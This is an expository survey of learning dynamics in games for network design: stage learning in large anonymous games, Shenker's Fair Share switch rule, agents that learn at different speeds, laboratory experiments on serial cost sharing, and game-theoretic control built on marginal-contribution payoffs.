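For example, suppose each agent plays a two-player game against a random opponent in every round. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then K = 1/2 is large enough. When 1% of agents switch, an agent's expected payoff changes by at most 0.01, because the agent meets a switcher only 1% of the time.

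The theorem about learning also requires approximate best-reply dynamics to converge. An action is an η-best reply to ρ if its expected payoff is within η of the highest available. An η-best-reply sequence is a series of distributions ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂, ... in which, at each step, all agents simultaneously move to η-best replies to the previous distribution. These dynamics converge if there is some η > 0 for which every such sequence eventually stops changing.

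This condition requires play to settle where one action is clearly best for all agents who share the same preferences. If two actions were both nearly best there, agents could drift between them indefinitely. The theorem therefore does not cover the two-link game, one of the simplest a network designer might set, because an even split makes both links equally good.

Kash and colleagues acknowledge that their agents learn only pure strategies. They suggest treating a selection of mixed strategies as additional actions, and report that this worked in experiments with rock-paper-scissors.

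### How stage learning works

The learning rule comes from Friedman and Shenker's *Learning and Implementation on the Internet* (1998). They studied agents who know very little about the payoffs or the other players and may act at quite different times. Shenker had earlier analysed the design of network switches for selfish users.

A stage learner starts with a randomly chosen base action. In each round it plays this action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries one of its other actions, each with equal probability. A stage lasts 1/ε² rounds, rounded up. The learner then takes the action with the highest average payoff during that stage as its new base action and begins the next stage.

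With an exploration rate of ε = 0.05, a stage lasts 400 rounds and includes about 20 experiments. With ε = 0.025, it lasts 1,600 rounds and includes about 40. A lower exploration rate disturbs the other agents less and gives each agent more experiments per stage, but it makes stages longer.

The rule is completely uncoupled because it uses only the agent's own actions and payoffs. Stage learners keep their base actions fixed long enough for everyone to measure what works. If they tried to reply to each round's play instead, they would be reacting to noise and to one another's reactions.

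### Why stage learners reach equilibrium

The main theorem, Theorem 3.5 in the 2011 article, concerns large anonymous games in which approximate best-reply dynamics converge. If ε is small enough, stage learners in these games follow an approximate best-reply sequence, except for a small fraction that err in each stage. After a finite number of stages, they are close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof combines a fact about averages with the smoothness of payoffs.

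During a stage, all agents keep their base actions and exploration rates, so the distribution of behaviour in the population stays the same. An agent's payoffs from any one action are then repeated draws from a fixed distribution, and their average approaches the true expected payoff. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of m draws misses the true value by δ or more with probability at most 2exp(−2mδ²), which is about 1.3% for δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000. A small enough ε gives each agent enough draws to bring its chance of picking a poor reply below any chosen level e. In an infinite population, at most a fraction e of agents then pick one.

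These mistakes and experiments change the population's behaviour slightly. Let ρ be the distribution of actions if nobody erred or explored, and let ρ̂ be the actual distribution. A fraction e of agents with the wrong base action can move the distribution by at most 2e, and exploration can move it by at most 2ε. The distance between ρ and ρ̂ is therefore at most 2(e + ε), and no expected payoff changes by more than 2K(e + ε), which is less than η/4 if e + ε is less than η/(8K).

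Suppose an action is more than η worse than the best reply to ρ. Moving from ρ to ρ̂ can raise that action's payoff by at most η/4 and lower the best reply's payoff by at most η/4, so the action is still more than η/2 worse than the best reply against ρ̂. An agent that learns an η/2-best reply to the actual population ρ̂ has therefore chosen an η-best reply to the undisturbed population ρ.

Kash and colleagues apply this reasoning one stage at a time. At the start, agents choose their base actions uniformly at random, so exploration leaves the distribution unchanged and ρ̂ equals ρ. In each later stage, all but a fraction e of agents switch to η-best replies to the previous undisturbed distribution, which gives the next distribution in an η-best-reply sequence, again with a small disturbance. The errors do not accumulate, because agents discard their old payoffs and learn afresh in every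 stage. Since every η-best-reply sequence stops changing, the learners' base actions also settle, except for the fraction who err.

The number of stages depends on how many best replies the game requires, not on how many agents there are, and it is often small. Suppose there is a unique best reply to the starting distribution and to every situation in which all agents choose the same action. After the first stage, nearly all agents with the same payoffs choose the same action, and a sequence that converges cannot return to an action it has left. The agents therefore need at most as many best replies as there are actions. Kash and colleagues point out that almost every game meets this condition.

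Real populations are finite, so there is always a tiny chance that everyone errs at once. For a large finite population, the theorem instead guarantees that in most rounds few agents err, and that agents play equilibrium strategies most of the time. The theorem also extends to agents with different payoff functions, as long as there are finitely many types and each type has enough agents for averages to be reliable.

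The theorem shows only that each game has some small enough ε that works. When preferences are private, the designer does not know which game the agents are playing and needs one ε that works for the whole family of possible games. If the family is finite, the designer can use the smallest of the required values. If it is infinite, some preferences might make two actions almost equally good, and the required ε could shrink towards zero. To rule this out, the designer needs a common limit on K and a common η for which best replies converge in all the games.

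### A few agents may do anything

Some participants in a real system will not follow the learning rule. If an agent plays a fixed strategy during each stage, the theorem already covers it by counting it as another agent that has made a mistake. A malicious agent might instead change its behaviour every round to mislead the others. Computer scientists use the term Byzantine for agents that may behave in any way. Kash and colleagues conjectured in 2009 that a few Byzantine agents would do little harm, and proved it in 2011.

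A Byzantine fraction β of the population can shift the distribution of actions by at most 2β in any round, so it can shift expected payoffs by at most 2βK. If β is less than η/(6K), then over a stage Byzantine agents can make the best reply look worse by less than η/3 and a bad action look better by less than η/3. An action more than η worse than the best reply will still look more than η/3 worse, so a learner with enough observations can tell the two apart.

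In the random-matching example with payoffs between 0 and 1, K is 1/2. If η is 0.1, the learners can tolerate any behaviour by up to about 3.3% of the population, or 333 agents in 10,000. The designer can influence this limit, because smoother payoffs have a lower K. The result holds whatever the Byzantine agents' motives, but it assumes that everyone else follows the learning rule.

### The joint project, worked through

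The joint-project game, which Kash and colleagues call the contribution game, shows what the theorem promises and how far practice can differ from it. Agents choose an effort x from 0 to 19 and earn 4xy − (x − 5)³, where y is the partner's effort. The expected payoff depends on the partner only through average effort, so a short calculation gives the best reply to any population:

| Average effort of the others | Best reply |
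|---|---|
| below 4.75 | 0 |
| 4.75 to 9.25 | 8 |
| 9.25 to 15.25 | 9 |
| above 15.25 | 10 |

From a uniform start, the best reply is effort 9 and then effort 8, but the margins are small. At first, effort 9 earns 278 on average, against 277 for effort 8. Once everyone plays 9, effort 8 earns 261 and effort 9 earns 260. The margin is wider at the equilibrium, where effort 8 earns 229, effort 9 earns 224 and effort 7 earns 216.

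The table also shows a second equilibrium, in which everyone contributes 0 and each agent earns 125 instead of 229. Best replies lead there from any start with an average effort below 4.75, as quickly as they lead to 8 from a higher start. A designer of this system would therefore have to make sure that agents start with enough effort.

The theorem's conditions are very demanding here. The payoffs to efforts 8 and 9 differ by only 1 on the way to equilibrium, so η must be less than 1. K is 722, because moving the whole population from effort 0 to effort 19, a distance of 2, changes the payoff to effort 19 by 1,444. The proof then requires ε to be less than 1/5,776, so each stage must last more than 33 million rounds. The same constants would guarantee tolerance of only about two Byzantine agents in 10,000. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but a designer cannot conclude from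 the theorem alone that learning will be fast in practice.

The simulations are much more encouraging. Kash and colleagues used ε = 0.05 and stages of 2,500 rounds, so an agent made about 125 experiments per stage, or six or seven for each of its 19 alternatives. With two agents, play was chaotic because each agent's mistakes led the other to reply badly. Ten agents learned successfully but often made mistakes. With 100 agents, everyone quickly came close to the equilibrium and significant mistakes were rare. Populations of up to 5,000 gave similar results.

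Random matching required 10,000 rounds because an agent learns little from a single partner. At the start, one round at effort 8 can earn anything from −27 to 581, depending on the partner, while the average payoffs of efforts 8 and 9 differ by 1. When payoffs depended on average effort instead, a single payoff showed an action's value almost exactly, so stages of 250 rounds were enough, and the number of stages stayed about the same. At the same exploration rate, an agent makes only 12 or 13 experiments in such a stage, fewer than its number of alternatives. It can still make progress because one trial is enough to judge an action, and it may try the actions it missed in the next stage.

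Kash and colleagues also tried Hart and Mas-Colell's payoff-based rule and Exp3, a no-regret rule for agents that see only their own payoffs. Both converged, though somewhat more slowly than stage learning. The theorem covers neither rule, so having a well-behaved game seems to matter more than the details of stage learning. In the 2009 simulations, random matching slowed a no-regret rule less than it slowed stage learning, because the no-regret rule used payoffs from the whole history of play.

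### Simulated networks and a currency

The contribution game gives all agents the same payoffs, and earlier work had shown that many learning rules behave well in large symmetric games. Kash and colleagues therefore tested stage learning in a game from Greenwald, Friedman and Shenker's *Learning in Network Contexts*, where two kinds of agents share a link and value a high transmission rate differently. Stage learners using stages of 250 rounds quickly found the equilibrium, even in a small population.

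A larger test resembled TCP, the Internet protocol that controls how fast computers send data. Agents chose sending rates from 0 to 10. All of them shared a link with capacity for an average rate of 5. A third of them also shared a link with capacity for an average rate of 2, and another third shared one with capacity for an average rate of 4. An agent's payoff was the rate it achieved minus half of the traffic it lost to congestion.

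In the unique equilibrium, the three groups send at rates of 2, 4 and 9, which average exactly 5. Ninety learners approached this equilibrium, with the agents limited to 2 settling first, then those limited to 4, and finally the rest, except for a small fraction who kept alternating between 9 and 10. When other agents experiment with lower rates, they leave some capacity unused, so a few agents can gain by sending at 10. Once too many do so, 9 is better again. Since demand exactly equals capacity at the equilibrium, small changes in behaviour can have large effects on payoffs, and the game does not strictly satisfy the continuity condition. Play nevertheless stayed close to equilibrium, and 100 runs with random capacities gave similar results on average.

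Learning in the TCP-like game took many rounds. Kash and colleagues used an exploration rate of 0.01 and stages of 50,000 rounds. Best replies need five stages, or 250,000 rounds, to converge from a uniform start, which is almost seven hours at ten rounds per second. So learning can take few stages and still be too slow for a network whose traffic changes every few minutes.

The last test used a scrip system, in which agents earn an internal currency by serving others and spend it on service for themselves. An agent with plenty of money has less reason to work, so its best action depends on how much it holds. The system is therefore not a large anonymous game, so Kash and colleagues changed the learning rule. Each agent kept a fixed policy during a stage, estimated how often it would request service and how often it would be chosen to provide it, and then calculated its best policy from these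 estimates.

The agents reached equilibrium policies quickly. Replacing 10% of them with newcomers after every stage made essentially no difference, and neither did giving half of the agents stages that were 11% longer. Kash and colleagues caution that much larger differences in stage length can lead agents to settle on strategies that are not a Nash equilibrium. The scrip agents also used an algorithm written for this particular game, so the result shows that the idea of stages also works in more complicated systems, but not that agents can learn in such systems without knowing the rules.

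All of these games were favourable to learning. The same article includes other games, each violating one of the theorem's conditions, in which stage learning is much slower or never reaches the equilibrium.

### Do large numbers make learning simpler?

The argument from design assumes that agents look for the action with the highest immediate payoff and do not try to influence one another's behavior. Kash and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that an agent in a large population has little influence to exploit. Two commentaries from 2007 support the idea, one with evidence about people and the other with theory.

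Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, describe an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator lost 10. Participants in groups of four played 300 rounds in pairs. In the last 50 rounds, they cooperated 65% of the time when the pairs were fixed, but only 15% of the time when the experimenter rearranged the pairs after every round.

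Simple learning models, in which people repeat whatever has paid well, predict that cooperation declines. They fail for fixed pairs, whose members can reward and punish each other, but do much better for people who keep changing partners. Both groups had four members, so the difference came from the matching, not the number of people. Erev and Roth stress that even in a large population, people who stay paired for a few rounds can learn to cooperate. Designers usually control the matching, so this result is more useful to them than a finding about size alone. But changing partners, which made behaviour simpler, also made the outcome worse, since the participants would have earned more by cooperating.

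Erev and Roth also report that variable payoffs consistently slow human learning, which agrees with the slow convergence under random matching in the contribution game. They claim only that simple models work in many important large games, not in all of them.

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, explain when an agent can ignore its influence on others. When agents are matched at random, an agent's choice may affect what its current opponent does next, but in a large population the agent is unlikely to soon meet that opponent again, or anyone that opponent has since met. If the system instead publishes statistics about everyone's play, one agent hardly affects them. In both cases, choosing the action with the highest immediate payoff is approximately optimal.

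The population has to be large relative to the agents' patience. Fudenberg and Levine note that in a population of any given size, an agent that is patient enough may do better by considering how its actions affect future play. A population large enough for impatient users to ignore this effect may therefore be too small for programs that run for years and value distant payoffs almost as much as immediate ones.

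## A worked case: sharing a congested link when only the switch can be designed

A large population can make a game easy to learn, but many switches serve only a few users, each of whom can badly delay the others. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1994; journal version 1995) showed that the designer of such a switch can still make learning easy by changing whose packets wait. The article works through a complete case of the general argument that Kash and colleagues made 15 years later.

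Many earlier schemes for controlling congestion relied on every computer running the same algorithm. Shenker gives three reasons to let users pursue their own interests instead. First, users often cannot say how much delay they would accept for a higher speed, though they can tell whether they are better off than a few minutes ago. Second, a compulsory algorithm becomes outdated as applications change. Third, it is vulnerable to cheating, even without malice. For example, a program that opens several connections at once to speed up a download takes more than its share.

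### The model

N users share one switch. User i sends packets at random times at an average rate rᵢ, and the switch can process one packet per unit of time on average. User i's queue, cᵢ, is the average number of its packets at the switch. Each user has a payoff Uᵢ(rᵢ, cᵢ) that rises with its rate and falls with its queue. Nobody else knows this payoff function, and users see only their own rates and queues.

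If the users' rates add up to x, their queues add up to

g(x) = x/(1 − x).

The total queue is therefore 1 when the switch is half loaded and 9 when it is 90% loaded. As long as the switch never idles while packets are waiting, the order of service cannot change this total, so the designer controls only how the users share it.

Under first-come-first-served, the usual rule, every packet waits equally long on average, so a user's queue is proportional to its rate:

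cᵢ = rᵢ/(1 − x).

Shenker's alternative, Fair Share, starts by numbering the users from the lowest rate to the highest. User 1 gets the queue it would have if everyone sent at its rate, which is g(Nr₁)/N. For each later user k, let Tₖ be what the total rate would be if everyone above k cut back to k's rate:

Tₖ = r₁ + ... + rₖ₋₁ + (N − k + 1)rₖ.

Then

cₖ = cₖ₋₁ + [g(Tₖ) − g(Tₖ₋₁)]/(N − k + 1).

Users k and above therefore split equally the extra queueing caused by raising their rates from rₖ₋₁ to rₖ. A user's queue depends only on its own rate and the rates of users who send less.

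A switch can achieve this division with priority classes. With four users, it would sort their traffic as follows, serving class A before class B, and so on:

| User | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | | | |
| 2 | r₁ | r₂ − r₁ | | |
| 3 | r₁ | r₂ − r₁ | r₃ − r₂ | |
| 4 | r₁ | r₂ − r₁ | r₃ − r₂ | r₄ − r₃ |

Suppose two users send at rates 0.1 and 0.5. The total rate is 0.6, so the total queue is 1.5. Under Fair Share, class A carries 0.1 from each user and has a queue of g(0.2) = 0.25, which the two users split equally. The rest of the queue belongs to the second user.

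| Rates | Queues, first-come-first-served | Queues, Fair Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.125 and 1.375 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 1.0 and 8.0 | 0.125 and 8.875 |

When the second user raises its rate to 0.8, the first user's queue quadruples under first-come-first-served but does not change under Fair Share.

### Why Fair Share is easy to learn

Suppose the first user's payoff is 1.5625r − c and the second's is 6.25r − c. Under Fair Share, the second user does better at a rate of 0.3 than at any lower rate, whatever the first user does. Once the second user sends at least 0.3, the first user's best rate is 0.1. The second user's best reply to 0.1 is 0.5. If both users play best replies simultaneously in each round, they reach these rates within three rounds from any start.

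Under first-come-first-served, the second user sends 0.6 and the first does best to send nothing, because each unit of its traffic would add 2.5 to its queue and is worth only 1.5625. The second user's payoff is 2.25, compared with 1.75 under Fair Share, so Fair Share protects light users partly at the expense of heavy ones.

Solving the game from the lightest user upwards also works for other preferences. Shenker shows that every game Fair Share produces has exactly one Nash equilibrium, provided the payoffs meet standard assumptions about their shape.

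The users' learning rules can also vary widely. Shenker models learning as a process of elimination in which each user starts with all possible rates and gradually rules some out. The only rates a user must discard are those whose best case is worse than the worst case of some other remaining rate. Under Fair Share, any mixture of rules that meet this weak requirement leads to the equilibrium.

Fair Share also prevents a patient or well-informed user from exploiting the others. Suppose one user, the leader, holds each sending rate long enough for the others to adjust, then picks the rate that gives it the best outcome. The result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. A leader can gain under first-come-first-served by sending more and making the others cut back. Under Fair Share, the Stackelberg equilibrium is the same as the Nash equilibrium, so users have no reason to try to become the leader.

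Finally, Shenker considers how fast users converge if they adjust by Newton's method. Each user estimates how far it is from its best rate and moves by the amount that would correct the error if nobody else moved. The lightest user's correction is right the first time, since heavier users do not affect it. Each heavier user's correction is then right once all the lighter users have settled. Near the equilibrium, the error therefore disappears, to a first approximation, within N rounds, where N is the number of users. This falls short of the standard that Kash and colleagues set, because the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of users, but it is quick for a switch with few users.

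Under first-come-first-served, play can diverge. Shenker gives the example of N identical users with payoff r − c. They multiply their error by 1 − N in each round, so it grows if there are more than two of them. This factor strictly applies only when the switch is nearly full, and users with this payoff would not send anything. But for identical users with payoff ar − c who do send, the factor is between (1 − N)/2 and 1 − N, so play diverges at any load if there are three or more of them.

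Ten users each have a payoff of 4r − c, and all play best replies at once. Under first-come-first-served, the equilibrium rate is about 0.069 per user. If they all start 0.001 below it, they move to 0.075, then to 0.041 and then to 0.231, which in total is more than twice the switch's capacity. They then all alternate between sending nothing and sending 0.5. Under Fair Share, the equilibrium rate is 0.05 per user. If they all start 0.001 below it, they overshoot to 0.059 and then settle at exactly 0.05.

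### Why no similar rule does as well

Shenker also claims that Fair Share is the only rule with these properties among those he calls monotonic. Monotonic rules treat all users alike, never let the switch idle while packets wait, and vary queues smoothly with rates. When a user sends more, its own queue grows and nobody else's shrinks. If one user's rate has no effect on another's queue, it must also have none when the second user sends less or others send more. The class includes first-come-first-served, last-come-first-served and several other common rules. Shenker had not found a rule outside the class that does as well as Fair Share, but he did not prove that none exists.

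Fair Share is the only rule in the class that guarantees a single equilibrium, and the only one that makes every Nash equilibrium a Stackelberg equilibrium, even when some users keep their rates fixed. It is also the only rule that always gives Newton's method the fast convergence described above, and the only one under which a user who has picked its best rate never prefers another user's combination of rate and queue.

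Fair Share is also the only rule in the class that is protective, meaning that no user's queue ever exceeds what it would be if everyone sent at that user's rate. The proof is short for two users. If both send 0.1, symmetry gives each a queue of 0.125. If the second user then sends more, the first user's queue cannot fall, because the rule is monotonic, and cannot rise, because the rule is protective. It therefore stays at 0.125, which is the Fair Share queue.

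Protection holds even if the other users are malicious or never optimise. It therefore covers the time before the users reach equilibrium, when guarantees about equilibrium do not apply.

Users who prefer not to search for a rate could report their payoff functions to the switch and let it calculate the Fair Share equilibrium. Shenker notes that no user can gain by lying.

The model describes one switch with random traffic. Shenker expected most of the results to extend to networks under the approximation that traffic leaving one switch reaches the next in the same random pattern. The fairness result does not extend, because users on different routes do not share the same resources. Fair Queueing, a rule for real switches that Shenker had helped design, is based on the same intuition as Fair Share but is not mathematically equivalent to it. In simulations, Fair Queueing gave light users lower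 delays and protected them from badly behaved users.

### The price: equilibria that could be better for everyone

An allocation is Pareto optimal if no feasible change would help one user without hurting another. The Fair Share equilibrium in the two-user example is not Pareto optimal. If the first user cut its rate from 0.1 to 0.09, the total queue would fall from 1.5 to 1.439. The switch could assign 0.105 of that queue to the first user and 1.334 to the second. The first user's payoff would then rise from 0.031 to 0.036, and the second's from 1.75 to 1.79.

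The users do not reach this allocation, because the first user bears only a quarter of the extra queueing that its traffic causes at the margin. The second user bears the rest, since Fair Share protects the light user from the heavy one but not the heavy user from the light one.

No rule in the monotonic class avoids this problem for all preferences. A selfish user stops raising its rate when the extra traffic is worth just as much to it as the extra queueing that it bears itself. For Pareto optimality, it should stop when the extra traffic is worth as much as all the extra queueing, whoever bears it. Any combination of rates can be an equilibrium for some preferences, so a rule that always gives Pareto-optimal equilibria would have to charge every user the full increase in the queue at every combination of rates. The users' queues would then have the form

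cᵢ = g(x) − hᵢ,

where hᵢ does not depend on user i's own rate. With two users, the queues must add up to g(x), so

g(r₁ + r₂) = h₁(r₂) + h₂(r₁).

The total queue would then be the sum of one part that depends only on the first rate and another that depends only on the second. It is not such a sum, because raising the first user's rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.14 to the total queue when the second user sends nothing and 0.83 when the second user sends at 0.5. The same argument works for more users.

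The problem comes from how queues grow, and other shared resources may not have it. For example, if the total cost were the sum of the squares of the rates, the designer could charge each user the square of its own rate, and every equilibrium would be Pareto optimal. The problem also depends on preferences being private, since a designer who knew them could build a rule with a Pareto-optimal equilibrium for those users.

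Some Fair Share equilibria are Pareto optimal, including all those among identical users. In the ten-user example, each user earns 0.1 under Fair Share, the most they can all earn, but only about 0.051 in the first-come-first-served equilibrium. Under any monotonic rule, an equilibrium can be Pareto optimal only if all users send at the same rate, and Fair Share achieves every such equilibrium. First-come-first-served never produces a Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

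Shenker proves that letting users send the switch an extra signal about their preferences does not help by itself, apart from rules whose equilibria cover only an exceptional set of outcomes. Signals do help if the switch may also idle while packets are waiting, so that the queues no longer have to add up to exactly g(x). Shenker had earlier constructed mechanisms of this kind whose equilibria are all Pareto optimal. The switch wastes no capacity at these equilibria, because if it did, all the users could do better. It only needs to be able to idle at other combinations of rates. But these mechanisms are much more complicated than a rule about whose packets go first, and Shenker does not show that users can learn to play them as easily as Fair Share.

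### Agents that learn at very different speeds

Friedman and Shenker developed Shenker's weak requirement on learning into a more general theory for agents on the Internet. *Learning to Play Network Games* (Greenwald, 1999) describes the conditions these agents face. An agent may not know its own payoff function or whether other agents exist. Links fail and users come and go, so an agent cannot tell why its payoff has changed. Some agents may update thousands of times as often as others because of differences in distance and processor speed.

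Friedman and Shenker call a learning rule reasonable if it has three properties. In an unchanging environment, it soon plays the action with the highest average payoff most of the time. It is responsive, meaning it adapts to a change within a bounded time, however long the agent has been playing. To do this, the agent has to keep experimenting and give more weight to recent payoffs than to old ones. The rule also satisfies a technical monotonicity condition. Stage learning is one reasonable rule.

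Reasonable learners can end up playing an action that is always worse than another. Greenwald illustrates this with a game in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player always earns 1 more from T than from B. With B deleted, the column player prefers L, so the game is dominance-solvable, with T and L as its only equilibrium. Now suppose the row player updates much more slowly than the column player. While the row player holds T, the column player learns to play L and the row player earns 1; while the row player holds B, the column player learns to play R and the row player earns 2. The row player therefore learns to play B, even if it does not understand the game or intend to lead.

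Dominance-solvable games are among the well-behaved classes, but Friedman and Shenker found that a designer needs a stronger condition when agents learn at different speeds. One action overwhelms another if its lowest possible payoff is higher than the other's highest. In the table, T does not overwhelm B, since T's payoff can be as low as 1 and B's as high as 2. If repeatedly deleting overwhelmed actions leaves a single outcome, reasonable learners reach that outcome regardless of their relative speeds. Fair Share games have this property, but first-come-first-served games in general do not.

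If several outcomes remain, the theorem guarantees only that play ends up among them, which can be a very loose prediction. Friedman and Shenker therefore proposed a narrower set, the serially Stackelberg-undominated set. It contains every action that survives repeated deletion of dominated actions under at least one order in which the agents might move, including simultaneous moves.

### Simulations

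Greenwald and colleagues compared these predictions with simulations of six learning rules: three reasonable ones, including stage learning, and three based on regret. They adapted all six to agents that see only their own payoffs and must respond to change. One player updated after every round, while the other updated after every A rounds and treated its average payoff over those rounds as a single result. A ranged from 1 to 10,000, and most simulations ran for 100 million rounds.

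In the game above, all six rules led to the Nash equilibrium when both players updated at the same rate. When one player updated slowly enough, all six led to the Stackelberg equilibrium of B and R. Greenwald reports that the change happened when A was between 100 and 1,000 for the reasonable rules and between 10 and 100 for the regret-based rules. Moderate differences in speed therefore did no harm in this game, but the regret-based rules, which have the strongest guarantees against arbitrary opponents, were more sensitive to them.

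In a game that can be solved by deleting overwhelmed actions, the players spent over 95% of their time at the Nash equilibrium for every value of A. The theorem covered only the reasonable rules, so this result was new evidence about the other three.

The players also spent over 95% of their time at the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, in which defection dominates cooperation but does not overwhelm it. A designer may therefore not need a game that meets the theorem's conditions. A slow player gains nothing by leading in this game, because the other player defects whatever the slow one does. The result fits the narrower solution concept, but a few small games are not enough to establish it.

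### Experiments with people

Economists call the Fair Share rule "serial cost sharing" and the first-come-first-served rule "average cost pricing", and apply both to many kinds of shared costs. Chen (2003), in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms*, tested the two rules on 484 people.

Participants played in pairs, each demanding between 1 and 12 units. A unit was worth 16.1 to one player and 20.1 to the other, and the total cost was the square of the total demand. Under average cost pricing, each player paid in proportion to their demand. Under serial cost sharing, the player with the lower demand paid half of what the total cost would be if both had demanded that amount, and the other paid the rest. Each player's payoff was ten times the difference between the value of their units and what they paid.

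Both games are dominance-solvable, with equilibrium demands of 4 and 6 under the serial rule and 4 and 8 under average cost pricing. Only the serial game can be solved by deleting overwhelmed actions. Under average cost pricing, the second player can also gain by leading. If it demands 12, the first player's best reply is 2. The second player's payoff then rises from 648 to 732, and the first player's falls from 164 to 42.

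Chen first gave participants the full payoff table and had them play eight rounds with a different partner each time. By the last round, 89% played the equilibrium under the serial rule and 81% under average cost pricing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Other participants knew only that they were in a game, how long it would last and which numbers they could choose. They played 150 rounds and saw only their own payoffs. In half of these sessions, the second player's choice was fixed for five rounds at a time, making that player a slow leader. The following table averages Chen's results for individual sessions or pairs. Equilibrium play means Nash play when both players moved at the same speed and Stackelberg play when one was slow. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum.

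| Speeds and partners | Equilibrium play, serial | Equilibrium play, average cost | Efficiency, serial | Efficiency, average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed, changing partners | 56% | 16% | 80% | 63% |
| Same speed, fixed partners | 67% | 22% | 80% | 62% |
| One slow, changing partners | 53% | 5% | 79% | 67% |
| One slow, fixed partners | 54% | 9% | 79% | 70% |

Taking away information hurt much more under average cost pricing than under the serial rule. The rules' Nash equilibria have similar efficiencies (88% and 84%), so most of the gap in earnings came from how well people learned. Learning was uneven even under the serial rule, where the share of equilibrium play ranged from 13% to 94% among fixed pairs who moved at the same speed.

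Chen reads the results as support for Friedman and Shenker's theory. The results show that dominance-solvability is not enough to make a game easy to learn, because both games were dominance-solvable. They are weaker evidence that deleting overwhelmed actions is the right test, since Chen compared only one game of each kind and the two differ in other ways. Under the serial rule, the player with the lower demand gets the same payoff from a given choice however much the other demands. Under average cost pricing, every change by one player alters the other's payoff, so both players have to learn from noisier results. A designer's choice between the two rules hardly depends on which explanation is right.

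To test whether the result depended on the payoffs she chose, Chen simulated learners in nine environments with different value and cost functions. The serial rule led to equilibrium faster in all of them, although only slightly when the value of extra units rose with demand. The advantage in earnings is less general. In eight of the nine environments, the two rules have the same equilibrium, so any difference in earnings must come from the time spent away from it.

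In a later laboratory study, *Congestion allocation for distributed networks*, Chen, Razzolini and Turocy (2007) also compared the two rules. The serial rule did significantly better with both complete and limited information.

In *An experiment on learning with limited information*, Friedman, Shor and colleagues (2004) had people play games in continuous time with little information about them. One was a dominance-solvable model of competing firms, in which the researchers found little evidence that play converged to the Nash equilibrium. When players updated at different frequencies, play moved towards the Stackelberg outcome, which favoured the slower player. But in Chen's average-cost sessions, slow leaders rarely reached the Stackelberg equilibrium, perhaps because they made only 30 choices each.

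Friedman and colleagues also tested serial cost sharing and found that play converged much more reliably, but this advantage shrank as they added players. Apparently, one player's experiments changed the payoffs of others, who then began to experiment themselves. The serial rule allows such cascades because it shields light users from heavy ones but exposes heavy users to every change by lighter ones. Sopher, Friedman and colleagues (2000) warned in *Asynchronous Learning with Limited Information*, an earlier version of the study, that even when play converges, it may do so too slowly to matter in practice.

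Adding agents had the opposite effect in Kash and colleagues' simulations, where the effects of individual experiments averaged out across many agents. This averaging works when each agent has little effect on the others and experiments independently of them. Either condition may fail at a congested switch with a moderate number of users, so the designer may also have to limit how much the users experiment.

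## Designing the agents' objectives as well as the rules

The designer of Shenker's switch can neither choose nor see what its users want. But an engineer who builds a fleet of drones or a field of sensors can write the payoff functions as well as the rules, because machines have no preferences until someone programs them. Jason Marden, Jeff Shamma, Gürdal Arslan, Adam Wierman, Na Li and others developed this approach, which engineers call game-theoretic control. *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control* (Gopalakrishnan, 2010) contrasts it with economics, where the decision makers are inherited rather than designed.

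Even when machines would obey orders, a central controller has to collect every machine's information and compute every machine's action, which becomes slow and fragile as the system grows. A game divides this work among the machines. Each one pursues a payoff that it can work out from nearby information, and the designer tries to choose payoffs that lead to a good result for the whole system.

### Two steps, joined by a class of games

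The designer must write payoff functions whose equilibria are good for the system and a learning rule that reaches an equilibrium. A learning rule that works with one set of payoffs may fail with another. Gopalakrishnan notes that most engineers had designed the payoffs and the learning rule together for a single application, which is difficult work that they cannot reuse in the next project.

The designer can separate the design of the payoffs from the design of the learning rule by fixing a class of games in advance. The payoffs must always produce a game in that class, and the learning rule must work in every such game. Gopalakrishnan compares this to the Internet Protocol, which lets programmers write applications without knowing what kind of cable will carry the data. Potential games are the usual choice because many learning rules converge in them.

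One such rule is joint strategy fictitious play. Each agent keeps a running average of what each action would have earned against the others' past play. It usually switches to the action with the highest average, but with a small probability it repeats its last action. In a potential game, play converges to a pure equilibrium. An engineer can keep the same payoffs and replace this rule with another that suits potential games.

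Li and Marden (2013), in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, add that learning in potential games is robust to delays and differences in clock speed, at least for "reasonable" rules. This cannot hold for every rule that sounds reasonable. Two firms choosing their outputs under linear demand play a potential game, yet a slow firm can learn to lead, as slow players did in Greenwald's simulations.

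### Paying each agent its marginal contribution

The designer still needs payoffs that produce a potential game. Let W(a) be the system's welfare when the agents choose the joint action a, and let W(∅, a₋ᵢ) be the welfare if agent i did nothing while the others carried on as before. Agent i's marginal contribution is

Uᵢ(a) = W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ).

Suppose the designer uses this as agent i's payoff, and the agent switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′. The second term does not depend on agent i's action, so it cancels:

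Uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

When an agent changes its action, the change in its payoff equals the change in welfare, so welfare is the game's potential function. Agents who take turns improving their own payoffs therefore raise welfare with every move. The joint action that maximizes welfare is always an equilibrium, because an agent that could gain by deviating from it would raise welfare above its maximum.

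For example, two agents each choose one of two sites to monitor. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4, and a second agent at a site adds no value.

| Outcome | Welfare | Payoffs with equal sharing | Payoffs with marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One at each | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Both at B | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

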